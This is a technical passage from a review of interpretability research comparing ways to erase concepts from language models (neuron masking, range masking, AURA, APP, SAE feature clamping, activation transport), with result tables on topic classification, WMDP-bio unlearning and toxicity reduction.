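For pronouns and verb forms, range masking removed at least as much of the target and did at most a quarter of the damage. It also raised perplexity less for pronouns, by an average of 0.6 compared with 2.0. With 100 passages per concept, each accuracy has a sampling error of up to 5 points, too small to explain differences this large.

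So range masking can work in Llama despite the heavy overlap on topics and emotions. But the experiment doesn't show why it worked so much better here, because several things changed at once. Haider and colleagues used 20% of the neurons and ranked them by differences between the concepts' means, which favours neurons whose ranges overlap less. The concepts are also closely tied to single output words, so a late neuron that raises the score of "she" may have little other effect. Running range masking on news topics with the same ranking would separate these explanations.

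### Five methods on two more models

Fereidouni and colleagues compared full masking, range masking, adaptive dampening, AURA and APP on Gemma-2-2B and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy on the target concept, then the average drop on the other concepts, both in points, except in the last column, which gives the smallest and largest rise in perplexity over the five datasets.

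| Model | Method | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Full masking | 71.0 / 59.4 | 28.4 / 18.7 | 12.6 / 8.7 | 36.4 / 19.4 | 25.9 / 12.5 | 10.9–23.6 |
| Gemma | Range masking | 69.9 / 54.7 | 27.6 / 19.4 | 12.5 / 8.9 | 35.7 / 18.9 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 0.7–2.3 |
| Gemma | Adaptive dampening | 56.7 / 40.9 | 14.5 / 9.4 | 9.6 / 6.4 | 23.9 / 11.8 | 17.6 / 8.1 | 0.4–1.2 |
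| Gemma | AURA | 12.8 / 6.5 | 15.1 / 3.9 | 2.7 / 4.7 | 17.0 / 7.7 | 6.9 / 3.6 | 1.2–2.8 |
| Gemma | APP | 27.6 / 5.1 | 35.6 / 0.8 | 6.6 / 1.5 | 12.6 / 1.3 | 9.2 / 1.2 | 0.1–0.6 |
| DeepSeek | Full masking | 6.2 / 0.8 | 28.7 / 17.1 | 14.7 / 7.8 | 18.3 / 4.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 1.4–6.9 |
| DeepSeek | Range masking | 6.7 / 1.1 | 30.3 / 13.0 | 14.8 / 7.0 | 18.1 / 3.2 | 14.4 / 5.4 | 0.4–1.3 |
| DeepSeek | Adaptive dampening | 6.0 / 1.0 | 19.1 / 6.9 | 12.1 / 5.0 | 13.6 / 2.1 | 12.1 / 3.1 | 0.2–0.8 |
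| DeepSeek | AURA | 8.1 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 | 9.9 / 3.2 | 24.1 / 3.0 | 5.1 / 1.3 | 0.2–0.6 |
| DeepSeek | APP | 19.8 / 1.3 | 19.3 / 0.9 | 10.6 / 0.7 | 16.0 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 0.7 | 0.03–0.3 |

On Gemma, range masking improves little besides fluency. For named entities, the difference between the loss on the target and the loss on the others is 0.134 under full masking and 0.135 under range masking, but full masking raises perplexity by 23.6 and range masking by 2.0. Range masking does noticeably less damage to the other concepts only on parts of speech, by about 5 points. This fits the low separability of Gemma's neurons. On the DeepSeek model, range masking is somewhat more precise. On AG News, it removes slightly more of the target than full masking, and the loss on the other categories is 4 points smaller.

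The lower damage from adaptive dampening, AURA and APP is harder to interpret, because they usually remove less of the target as well. Comparing a method with full masking on a random share of the texts can show whether it is merely weaker. On DBpedia, full masking lowers Gemma's score by 36.4 points on the target and 19.4 on the other subjects. Masking the neurons on only about 35% of the texts would reduce those losses to about 12.6 and 6.7 points. APP also removes 12.6 points from the target but lowers the other subjects by only 1.3, so it is more precise than full masking on a share of the texts. The same is true on the other Gemma datasets and on the DeepSeek model.

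On Gemma, adaptive dampening mostly fails to improve meaningfully on random dilution, which applies full masking to a random share of the texts. On AG News, it lowers performance by 14.5 points on the target categories and 9.4 on the others. Fully masking 51% of the texts would produce the same loss on the targets and a loss of 9.5 points on the others. Adaptive dampening also beats random dilution by less than a point on emotions, DBpedia and named entities, so on these four datasets it works essentially as a weaker dose of full masking. It does better on parts of speech and in most of the DeepSeek results. AURA's results on Gemma are mixed. It clearly beats dilution on AG News, but on emotions it harms the other concepts more than the target. Random dilution is an easy standard to beat, and fully masking fewer, better-chosen neurons might do better.

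APP is precise, but it isn't an effective eraser. On DBpedia in Gemma, it removes 12.6 points from the target, compared with 36.4 for full masking, and for named entities it removes 9.2 compared with 25.9. The tables list losses but not starting accuracies, so it is unclear how much recognition remains even after full masking. APP also has no strength setting that could close the gap. It removes more than full masking in two cases. On AG News in Gemma, it removes 35.6 points compared with 28.4, and the other categories lose 0.8 points instead of 18.7. On parts of speech in the DeepSeek model, it removes 19.8 points compared with 6.2, and the other categories lose 1.3 points instead of 0.8.

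Two features of the comparison favour APP. It can act on every neuron in the layer, not just a selected share, and spreading the change may help, as it seemed to when Haider and colleagues applied a narrow range to all of Llama's neurons. APP also uses activations from the same concepts it is then tested on preserving, whereas in practice nobody can list everything a model should keep. Perplexity partly measures damage to what the labels leave out, and by that measure APP did the least harm in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was parts of speech on the DeepSeek model, where AURA raised perplexity by 0.25 and APP by 0.27.

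### Late layers and the answer token

The main accuracy tests in both studies alter values in the last layer or one close to it, and only at the token where the model gives its answer. A method that is precise there may not be precise earlier in the network, because later layers then process the altered values.

Haider and colleagues applied steering and the removal of a direction in the middle of Llama, at layer 14. They also compared full masking with range masking in every layer of GPT-2, on the emotions dataset with 20% of the neurons. Averaged over the six emotions, the losses in points for a selection of GPT-2's layers were:

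| Layer | Full masking: target | Full masking: others | Range masking: target | Range masking: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 84 | 51 | 56 |
| 6 | 69 | 77 | 38 | 38 |
| 9 | 51 | 44 | 57 | 44 |
| 10 | 43 | 14 | 53 | 23 |
| 12 | 57 | 6 | 57 | 5 |

In layers 3 and 6, neither method affected the target emotion more than the other emotions, and range masking did less damage mainly because its overall effect was weaker. Visible separation between the concepts did not guarantee precise erasure. On AG News, the activation curves in GPT-2 begin to separate around layers 5 and 6, yet range masking in layer 9 still caused a 44-point drop on the other emotions. In layer 10, it removed more of the target than full masking did, but it also did more damage. The last layer was the only one where both methods removed more than half of the target with little damage, and the difference between them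 there was about one point.

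## Erasure experiments on sparse autoencoder features

SAEs are supposed to reduce the overlap that limits erasure on ordinary neurons. If each SAE feature responded to a single concept, full masking would be enough. A researcher could set the features for sports to zero without changing anything else, because those features would be inactive on all other text. Range masking and APP would do almost the same thing, since every activation of such a feature would come from the target. If partial suppression does better than full masking on SAE features, either the features still respond to more than one concept or the researcher has masked the wrong ones.

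### Five methods on features

Fereidouni and colleagues repeated their comparison of five methods on four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and one for the DeepSeek model. They again intervened only at the answer token, after the last transformer block. The table shows results for the DeepSeek SAE and for the largest and sparsest Gemma SAE, which has about 65,000 features, 93 of them active at a time. As before, each cell gives the loss of accuracy in points, first on the target concept and then on the other concepts, except in the last column, which gives the smallest and largest rise in perplexity.

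| SAE | Method | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Full masking | 67.6 / 67.6 | 67.4 / 7.1 | 41.5 / 29.5 | 41.3 / 13.8 | 55.3 / 17.1 | 1.7–5.5 |
| Gemma | Range masking | 67.6 / 62.4 | 67.2 / 8.5 | 41.4 / 26.8 | 41.2 / 15.9 | 55.2 / 5.4 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Gemma | Adaptive dampening | 67.5 / 57.9 | 66.9 / 7.7 | 41.3 / 23.0 | 41.1 / 18.9 | 54.1 / 4.7 | 0.2–0.5 |
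| Gemma | AURA | 61.5 / 20.9 | 59.3 / 1.5 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 41.3 / 5.5 | 55.4 / 3.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Gemma | APP | 58.1 / 27.8 | 62.4 / 2.2 | 26.8 / 3.6 | 41.1 / 1.2 | 54.1 / 3.3 | 0.1–0.3 |
| DeepSeek | Full masking | 42.2 / 17.7 | 50.1 / 30.1 | 9.8 / 0.8 | 52.0 / 2.2 | 60.3 / 30.3 | 3.1–31.0 |
| DeepSeek | Range masking | 42.0 / 6.7 | 49.7 / 4.4 | 9.8 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 1.7 | 59.6 / 5.5 | 1.9–15.4 |
| DeepSeek | Adaptive dampening | 37.5 / 3.6 | 46.5 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 0.5 | 49.9 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 4.5 | 1.5–12.2 |
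| DeepSeek | AURA | 42.4 / 1.0 | 52.2 / 0.8 | 9.8 / 0.9 | 66.4 / 1.2 | 60.4 / 1.5 | 1.4–6.3 |
| DeepSeek | APP | 32.5 / 1.8 | 50.7 / 2.0 | 9.8 / 0.6 | 66.0 / 0.8 | 58.1 / 1.4 | 1.3–7.1 |

APP was precise on ordinary neurons but usually removed little of the target concept, and it removed much more when applied to SAE features. On DBpedia in Gemma, it lowered target accuracy by 12.6 points on neurons and by 41.1 points on SAE features. Fully masking the SAE features lowered target accuracy by 41.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 13.8 points, compared with 1.2 for APP. Results for named entities followed the same pattern. On emotions, however, APP removed only about two thirds as much as full masking, even on SAE features.

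AURA improved even more. On emotions in the ordinary Gemma model, it harmed the other concepts more than the target, but with SAE features it lowered the target by 37.4 points and the others by only 3.7. AURA suppresses each unit according to how well that unit alone detects the concept, so it barely changes a layer whose units are all weak detectors. Its stronger effect on SAEs suggests that single features detect these concepts better than single neurons do.

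Fereidouni and colleagues compared each method's difference scores on the four Gemma SAEs with its scores on the ordinary model. Five datasets and separate scores for accuracy and confidence give 40 comparisons per method. APP scored higher on the SAE in 38 of them, AURA in all 40, and full masking in only 19. They conclude that coarse methods do not benefit from the better separation of concepts in SAEs. But range masking and adaptive dampening are also partial methods, and in the published tables they score higher on the SAE in 22 and 29 comparisons, respectively. The next table splits the counts by type of score and adds the average losses over the four SAEs and five datasets.

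| Method | Accuracy score higher on SAE (of 20) | Confidence score higher on SAE (of 20) | Average loss on target | Average loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 19 | 19 | 46.2 | 7.1 |
| AURA | 20 | 20 | 47.6 | 7.3 |
| Adaptive dampening | 17 | 12 | 50.9 | 23.5 |
| Range masking | 16 | 6 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Full masking | 15 | 4 | 51.2 | 31.7 |

Range masking is a form of partial suppression, but its results are much closer to those of full masking than to those of APP, so the difference in results is not simply between partial and full suppression. By accuracy alone, full masking also did better on SAEs in 15 of 20 cases, so its poor total comes mostly from confidence.

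Full masking had the worst score of the five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons on the Gemma SAEs. The four exceptions all concern accuracy. Three are on DBpedia, where adaptive dampening scored lower, and the fourth is AG News on the SAE in the first table, where full masking had the best score, 0.602 against APP's 0.601. There, however, full masking lowered the model's confidence in the right label almost as much on the other categories (0.428) as on the target category (0.434). The model still picked the right label for most of the other stories, but with much lower probability.

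### How much of the gap is dose?

On parts of speech, full masking damaged the other concepts as much as the target. Fereidouni and colleagues may have masked too much. On Gemma, they zeroed the top 20% of units for emotions and DBpedia and the top 30% for the other datasets. Thirty per cent of the SAE's 65,000 features is almost 20,000, and only 93 are active at once, so masking that many could remove nearly everything the SAE passes on.

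The lists were in fact much shorter. Haider and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix on SAEs, where they compare full masking with range masking on DBpedia. They first apply the 10% filter for rarely active features, and take the top 20% of what is left. Their counts for two of the Gemma SAEs are:

| SAE | Active on an average text | Active on any text of a concept | Left after the 10% filter | Set to zero |
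|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | 226 | 1,024 | 409 | 81 |
| 65,000 features | 153 | 1,318 | 296 | 59 |

The erasure results in this appendix match those of Fereidouni and colleagues to within rounding, and the two papers share three authors. The results apparently come from the same runs, so they are not independent confirmation. They still show that fully masking a small number of features can do serious damage. Setting 81 features to zero lowered scores on the other subjects by 17 points, and setting 59 to zero lowered them by 18. Range masking on the same features reduced those losses to 14 and 10 points.

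Erasing 59 of 65,000 features is still a large intervention. If all 59 are active on a text, they make up 39% of its active features, and they are the largest ones because they were ranked by average activation. Fereidouni and colleagues plot one feature with values between roughly 400 and 560 on all four kinds of news, and another with values between about 15 and 45. If the SAE's decoder gives both a similar weight, zeroing the first changes the layer's output far more than zeroing the second.

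The target losses in the first table also suggest that too much was masked. On every Gemma dataset, full masking, range masking and adaptive dampening reduced accuracy on the target by almost the same amount, whereas on ordinary neurons adaptive dampening had reduced it much less than the other two. The most likely explanation is that all three methods left the model with no more accuracy on the target to lose. Masking beyond that point only adds to the damage. Fully masking fewer features might have removed as much with less harm, but neither study varied the number of features.

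The range's contribution to the gap can still be measured, because full masking and range masking act on the same features and remove equal amounts of the target on the Gemma SAEs. Masking only within a range lowers the average damage by 6.5 points, from 31.7 to 25.2. Range masking did less damage in 18 of the 20 cases and slightly more in the other two, AG News and DBpedia with the sparsest SAE. APP lowers the average by another 18 points. It removes about 90% as much of the target as full masking, but this explains little of the total gap, because fully masking the features on a random 90% of texts would still do 28.6 points of damage to the other concepts.

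Most of the improvement on Gemma therefore came with the switch to methods that use the other concepts' activations to decide which features to suppress and how strongly. AURA supports this, since it multiplies all of a feature's activations by the same factor yet did as well as APP. Fereidouni and colleagues also attribute both methods' success to their use of this information. But this explanation concerns how units are chosen, so it gives little reason to avoid setting well-chosen units to zero.

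On the DeepSeek SAE, by contrast, range masking alone cut the average loss on other concepts from 16 points to 4, close to APP's 1.3, with almost no change in removal. Restricting suppression to a range thus accounted for most of APP's reduction in this loss on the DeepSeek SAE, but only a quarter of it on another SAE.

Results on the sparser Gemma SAEs also suggest that full masking can exploit cleaner features. Between SAEs of equal size, full masking usually had a higher accuracy score on the sparser one, in seven of eight comparisons excluding parts of speech, where its score was always zero. On AG News, its loss on other categories fell from 46 to 16 points in the smaller SAEs and from 31 to 7 in the larger ones. APP's accuracy score was lower on the sparser SAE in seven of ten comparisons.

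A feature that is active only on the target shows where full masking should win. Suppose it is active on a share p of target texts and on no others. A random target text then beats a random other text with probability p and ties with it otherwise. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2
AURA's factor = 2(1 − AUROC) = 1 − p

AURA cuts the feature to a tenth of its value if p is 0.9 but only to 80% if p is 0.2, although suppressing it completely would harm nothing else. Full masking is the right treatment for this feature, but the filter may exclude it. The filter removes any feature active on fewer than 10% of a concept's texts, which could include a feature for cricket when the target is sports. On DBpedia it removed 60% of the features that were active on a concept in the smaller SAE and 78% in the larger one. The remaining features are then ranked by activation, which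 favours those with large values. Together, the two steps favour big, general features over small, specific ones, which is roughly the opposite of what full masking needs.

A fairer test would rank features by how well they separate the target from everything else, then fully mask increasing numbers of them, as Karvonen and colleagues do in *SAEBench*. If full masking did no more damage than APP when both removed the concept equally well, the present gap would be due to how many features were masked and which ones. If full masking still did more damage, then taking the activation into account would itself help limit the damage.

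### Perplexity and the SAE's own error

On the DeepSeek model, APP raised perplexity much more when it acted on SAE features (by 1.3 to 7.1) than when it acted on neurons (by 0.03 to 0.27). On Gemma, the increases were similar, at 0.08 to 0.57 on neurons and 0.08 to 0.88 across the four SAEs.

Some of this rise could be the SAE's reconstruction error, since Fereidouni and colleagues do not say whether their baseline includes the SAE. If it doesn't, the error adds the same amount to every result for a given SAE, provided that the researchers used the same neutral text each time. The smallest rise for the DeepSeek SAE is 1.3, so the error can't add more than that unless suppressing features improves the model's predictions. At least 5.8 of the 7.1 points on parts of speech must then come from the suppression. For the Gemma SAEs, the limit on the error's contribution is 0.08 to 0.17.

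APP's larger effect on the target explains part of the remaining rise in perplexity. APP took 66 points from the target on DBpedia with the SAE and 16 without it, and 58 rather than 9.5 on named entities. But perplexity rose most on parts of speech, where removal improved modestly, from 20 points to 32.5. Nouns and verbs occur in every sentence, so suppressing their features probably disturbs ordinary text more often than suppressing a news topic does. The SAE's error could account for the entire difference only on Emotions, where APP removed about 10 points with or without the SAE and perplexity rose by 1.3, the most that the error could contribute.

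The SAE may also fit this model badly. Fereidouni and colleagues cite a collection trained on Llama-3.1-8B as its source, but the DeepSeek model had further training after Llama. If the SAE came from that collection, it was reconstructing activations it had not been trained on.

### Negative values instead of zero

Zeroing features was often too strong in the experiments above, but Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found it too weak to remove knowledge about biological weapons from two small instruction-tuned Gemma models. They tested the models on the 1,273 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-bio. Gemma-2b-it answered 44% correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

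They first studied a single feature in layer 9 of the model's 18 layers. It responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and its highest value on the WMDP-bio questions was 10.9. Their example question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. Whenever the feature became active, they replaced its value with a fixed one:

x′ = −c if x > 0
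x′ = 0 otherwise

With full masking (c = 0), the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%, and little had changed at c = −5. The probability of the right answer began to fall between −10 and −15, and at around −18 to −20 the model chose one particular wrong answer with a probability above 99%. Its predictions on ordinary web text barely worsened, and its accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop until c went below −30.

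The model was confident in a false answer, whereas losing the relevant knowledge would have left it uncertain. Negative clamping is a form of steering, because an SAE feature of this kind is never negative in normal use. Clamping it to −20 pushes the hidden state against the feature's direction, by more than the feature ever pushes it forwards. The model still chose the correct option in 5 of the 24 orders of the answer options, and on other questions and features the number of orders affected ranged from 2 to 24.

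Farrell and colleagues conclude that negative values are necessary and that zeroing is ineffective. This conclusion is based on the experiment with one feature and may not hold when many features are zeroed. Fereidouni and colleagues zeroed dozens of features at the last possible point, and the model apparently lost the target label completely. When a feature is zeroed in layer 9, other features and other tokens can still carry the missing information, and nine more layers can use it. Such redundancy also made zeroing less effective in the earlier experiments on neurons.

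For a broader test, Farrell and colleagues used an SAE with 16,000 features in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b-it. They discarded features active on more than a set share of Wikipedia text, for example 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they are active on texts about hazardous biology. They then clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces altered activations while Wikipedia text produces the usual ones.

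Clamping and RMU could lower accuracy on WMDP-bio to similar levels. At those levels, clamping did more damage than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions but apparently less to predictions on web text. Clamping 10 features harmed those predictions less than clamping 20 or 50. Multiplying activations by a negative number instead of fixing them at one value gave similar unlearning but more side effects, particularly with several features at once. This may be because a negative multiplier turns the strongest activations into the most extreme negative values.

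The side effects are probably larger than measured, because the unrelated questions used to test for them covered only American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. The feature in the case study responds to natural selection, a school biology topic, so suppressing it to block a question about dangerous pathogens may well also block harmless questions, such as how finches evolved.

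Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the feature's own direction matters or whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. They kept the original features as triggers, but each time one became active they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and harmed the model more on web text. In Gemma-2b-it, random features worked as well as the original ones, so the SAE was useful mainly for detecting the topic. The wrong answers there could have come from disturbing the model whenever the topic appeared.

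### Acting only when the concept is present

If much of the effect comes from detection, improving the detector makes sense. Clamping already changes a feature only on tokens where it is active, but a single feature can easily activate on unrelated text. With a threshold of 1%, ten features could together be active on up to 10% of the tokens in ordinary text, and fifty features on up to 50%. This may be why clamping more features raised the loss on web text.

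A stricter condition looks at many features, or at the whole text, before changing anything. Suppose a detector recognises a share t of target texts and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If its errors have nothing to do with how strongly the intervention affects a text, then

loss on target = t × D
loss on others = f × D′

where D and D′ are the losses without the detector. Take full masking of AG News on the Gemma SAE with 16,000 features and 285 active, where the losses were 67.6 and 46.2 points. A detector with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 would turn them into 64.2 and 2.3. APP's losses on the same SAE were 66.9 and 4.1. A good switch could therefore make even full masking about as precise as APP, at least by this measure.

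The measure favours such a switch because every text in AG News has one label. When a text combines several topics, the intervention also suppresses any other information the chosen features carry. A report on a football club's debts would trigger the detector for sports, and full masking could then also damage the model's representation of the debts. APP would treat each activation separately and might spare some of that content. The switch also has no effect on texts the detector misses, whereas a permanent reduction still has some.

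Research on conditional removal continued after Farrell and colleagues' discouraging result. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic, as its title indicates. Papers on selective removal through SAEs were still appearing in September 2026, including *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026).

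### Making the removal permanent

Clamping changes activations but not weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the SAE. Farrell and colleagues point out that the original knowledge is still in the model, so they consider the method useful mainly when people can access the model only through a company's interface.

A researcher can remove an SAE feature's direction from a model's weights by editing every matrix that adds to the hidden state so that it no longer writes along that direction. Suau and colleagues write AURA's change into a row of weights, but that isn't possible here because no row of the model computes an SAE feature. Removing the direction affects every input, including those where the feature would have been inactive. It also affects other features, because tens of thousands of directions can't all be at right angles in a space of a few thousand dimensions.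 If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the removed one, it loses a component equal to 30% of its length.

Fine-tuning is more flexible. The researcher trains the model until the chosen features stay inactive on texts about the target, while a second term in the training objective keeps activations on other texts close to their old values. The finished model needs no SAE and runs at its normal speed. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues presented CRISP in 2025 as a method for unlearning concepts persistently with SAEs. However, the SAE was trained on the original model's activations, so fine-tuning can silence a feature by moving the information behind it to a direction the SAE does not detect, rather than removing it.

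## Experiments on generated text

Suau and colleagues made the main direct comparison of full masking and partial suppression on freely generated text. They tried to reduce toxicity in seven models: GPT2-XL, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, MPT-7B, MPT-30B, Llama-2 (7B) and Mistral-7B.

From their 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, they scored every neuron in the feed-forward layers, 655,360 of them in MPT-7B alone. The toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts of at most 20 tokens each. If every prompt carried the same risk q per continuation, the score would be

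score = 1 − (1 − q)²⁵

so halving q does not halve a high score. A fall from 0.74 to 0.34, for example, is a reduction by a factor of 2.2, but q falls from about 5% to under 2%, a factor of 3.

For zeroing and constant dampening, Suau and colleagues report the settings that lowered toxicity most while keeping the increase in perplexity below 2. They apparently chose these settings using the same toxicity score that they report. This slightly favours the two methods over AURA, which has no settings to tune.

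### Partial suppression did better on MPT-7B

The table compares the methods on MPT-7B, which had a toxicity score of 0.333 and a perplexity of 5.98 before any intervention. Neurons "above chance" are those with an AUROC over 0.5.

| Intervention | Neurons changed | Toxicity divided by | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | best number | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Zeroing | all above chance | – | over 1,000 |
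| Constant dampening | best number | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| Constant dampening | all above chance | – | over 1,000 |
| AURA | all above chance | 1.8 | 0.34 |

Toxicity rose when Suau and colleagues zeroed more than about 2,000 neurons, only 0.3% of the total. This rise seems to have limited zeroing more than the perplexity limit did, since the best setting increased perplexity by only 0.06 when an increase of 2 was allowed. Halving the activations instead let them go on to about 4,000 neurons. On this model, this partial suppression removed far more toxicity than zeroing did with any number of neurons they tried.

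The comparison between AURA and constant dampening is less clear, because AURA removed less toxicity but also damaged the model less. Suau and colleagues describe the two trade-offs as very similar, so AURA's main benefit is that it needs no tuning. It still depends on having a separate factor for each neuron. Applying one constant factor to every neuron that detected toxicity better than chance destroyed the model, while AURA changed the same neurons and left it usable because most of its factors are close to 1.

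### Zeroing did better on Mistral-7B and Llama-2

Two of the seven models gave the opposite result. The last two columns show the change, in points, in the average score on five tests of common sense and factual knowledge.

| Model | Toxicity divided by: zeroing | Toxicity divided by: AURA | Perplexity: zeroing | Perplexity: AURA | Test average: zeroing | Test average: AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
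| GPT2-XL | 1.1 | 1.3 | −1% | −3% | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0% | +6% | +0.3 | −2.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0% | +3% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1 | 1.8 | +1% | +6% | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| MPT-30B | 1.1 | 1.6 | +1% | +5% | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | +32% | +33% | −4.0 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 2.2 | +9% | +12% | −0.4 | −0.1 |

On Mistral-7B, zeroing cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity by 0.54, while AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72. When Suau and colleagues varied the constant dampening factor for this model, 0 (full masking) worked best. The exception is not due to the toxicity classifier, because HONEST, a test based on a list of hurtful words, shows the same split, with zeroing ahead on Mistral-7B and Llama-2 and AURA ahead on the other five models.

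However, zeroing lowered Mistral-7B's score on the quiz questions of TriviaQA by 6.5 points, compared with 2.6 under AURA. The model's average score barely changed because its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 5.4 points.

On Llama-2, zeroing removed more toxicity than AURA at almost the same perplexity, but it lowered scores by 17 points on TriviaQA and by 4.5 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. The chosen setting used 1.94 of the allowed 2 points of perplexity. Zeroing fewer neurons would probably have removed less toxicity and preserved more knowledge, so these figures do not show which method is more precise when both remove the same amount of toxicity.

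Suau and colleagues point to the architecture as a possible explanation. Llama-2 and Mistral-7B use SwiGLU, a gated form of the feed-forward network. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

FFN(H) = (swish(H W_g) ⊙ H W_u) W₂

where swish is a function much like gelu and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each intermediate number is now a product of two values, and Suau and colleagues count both as neurons. If AURA scales both by 0.8, the product shrinks to roughly 0.64 of its size, so AURA's dose in a gated model can be larger than its factors suggest. This might help to explain why AURA raised perplexity most on these two models. It does not explain why zeroing removed so much more toxicity there. The two models also differ from the others in their training data and in how they normalise hidden states.

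Later studies used gated models but did not test this suggestion. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) found that AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.0 in Gemma-2-2B and 3.1 in Llama-3-8B. Both models are gated, so gating evidently doesn't prevent AURA from working. But they compared AURA with steering methods, not with zeroing, and Wang and colleagues' work on image-text models has no zeroing baseline either. A proper test would compare zeroing and dampening in two models that differ only in whether their feed-forward networks are gated.

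### What the reduction in toxicity costs

Suau and colleagues showed annotators pairs of continuations, one from the original model and one from the model with AURA, for 100 prompts per model. Five people judged each pair. On average, they found AURA's text less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, with no difference in the rest. The claim that AURA's text was about half as toxic only loosely summarizes these choices, because nobody rated toxicity on a scale. Human readers also noticed a loss of quality that was largely not reflected in perplexity on Wikipedia.

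The annotators also found AURA's text less coherent with the prompt than the original model's in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. The loss was greatest on Llama-2, where they preferred the original's coherence in 50% of cases and AURA's in 7%. They did not judge text from models with zeroed neurons, so it is unknown whether they would have rated that text better or worse on the two models where zeroing removed more toxicity.

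The drop in coherence does not seem to explain the drop in toxicity. AURA's continuation was less toxic in 39% of the cases where it was less coherent, and in 40% of those where it was more coherent. If AURA had worked mainly by producing broken text, the first figure should have been much higher.

AURA also reduced factual knowledge, lowering the TriviaQA score by 15.5 points on Falcon-7B and 9.4 on MPT-7B. Zeroing the best number of neurons changed the score by less than a point on either model. AURA's longer answers explain only part of its drop. Only exact matches count as correct, so "The Orioles come from Baltimore" is marked wrong when the expected answer is "Baltimore". When Suau and colleagues accepted such answers on Falcon-7B, the score still fell by about 9 points. Length therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the drop, though they state that it accounts for half or more.

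An instruction in the prompt is a simpler way to reduce toxicity, and Suau and colleagues tested how it combines with AURA in Falcon-7B-instruct, an instruction-trained version of Falcon. Asking the model to be polite cut toxicity by an average factor of 1.28. AURA alone cut it by a factor of 2.20, and the two together by 2.35, so the instruction added little on average. Hostile instructions raised toxicity by an average factor of 1.58, but with AURA, the average score under these instructions was below that of the original model without any instruction.

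One hostile prompt consisted of an instruction not to say anything nice, followed by the start of a sentence about giraffes. The original model's continuation described them as ugly, stupid and overrated. With AURA, the continuation described them as large hoofed mammals found in Africa. AURA weakened the hostile tone, but the model could still write about giraffes.

### Moving activations to non-toxic values

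Rodriguez and colleagues move activations to the values they take on harmless text instead of towards zero. Their method, activation transport, learns a map for each neuron that turns its distribution of activations on toxic text into its distribution on non-toxic text. If both distributions are normal, with means m₁ and m₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, the map is

T(x) = m₀ + (s₀ / s₁)(x − m₁)
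x′ = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

The strength λ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full map. If the two distributions have equal spread, the full map subtracts the difference between their means, as steering does. Unlike zeroing, this keeps the differences between toxic texts.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested a linear version of the map, Linear-AcT, on RealToxicityPrompts. At full strength, it cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma-2-2B and 4.3 on Llama-3-8B. A simpler version that only shifts the mean did about as well. The researchers, who developed the method at Apple, list its side effects on Gemma-2-2B alongside those of other methods, including the steering methods ActAdd and ITI-c.

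| Method | Toxicity divided by | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| ActAdd | 1.1 | 14.69 | 53.0 |
| AURA | 2.0 | 14.18 | 53.0 |
| ITI-c | 5.6 | 14.90 | 52.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 7.5 | 14.79 | 51.3 |

AURA removed less toxicity than every method except ActAdd, but it also did the least damage. Because AURA has no strength setting, the comparison can't show how much damage it would do if it removed as much toxicity as Linear-AcT. Still, moving activations fully to the right value can work better than moving them partway towards zero, so dampening may help partly because it avoids moving them all the way to a bad value. *LinEAS*, a later steering method from Apple, learns the changes for all layers together and can select the neurons automatically. It reportedly beats similar methods on toxicity.

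### The examples matter as much as the rule

AURA's formula also works in models that read images, provided that the examples used to find the neurons suit the model. Wang and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. On harmful requests from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, the share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. They had found the neurons with image-text examples drawn partly from the same benchmark. These examples did not overlap with the test questions, but their similarity to them probably helped.

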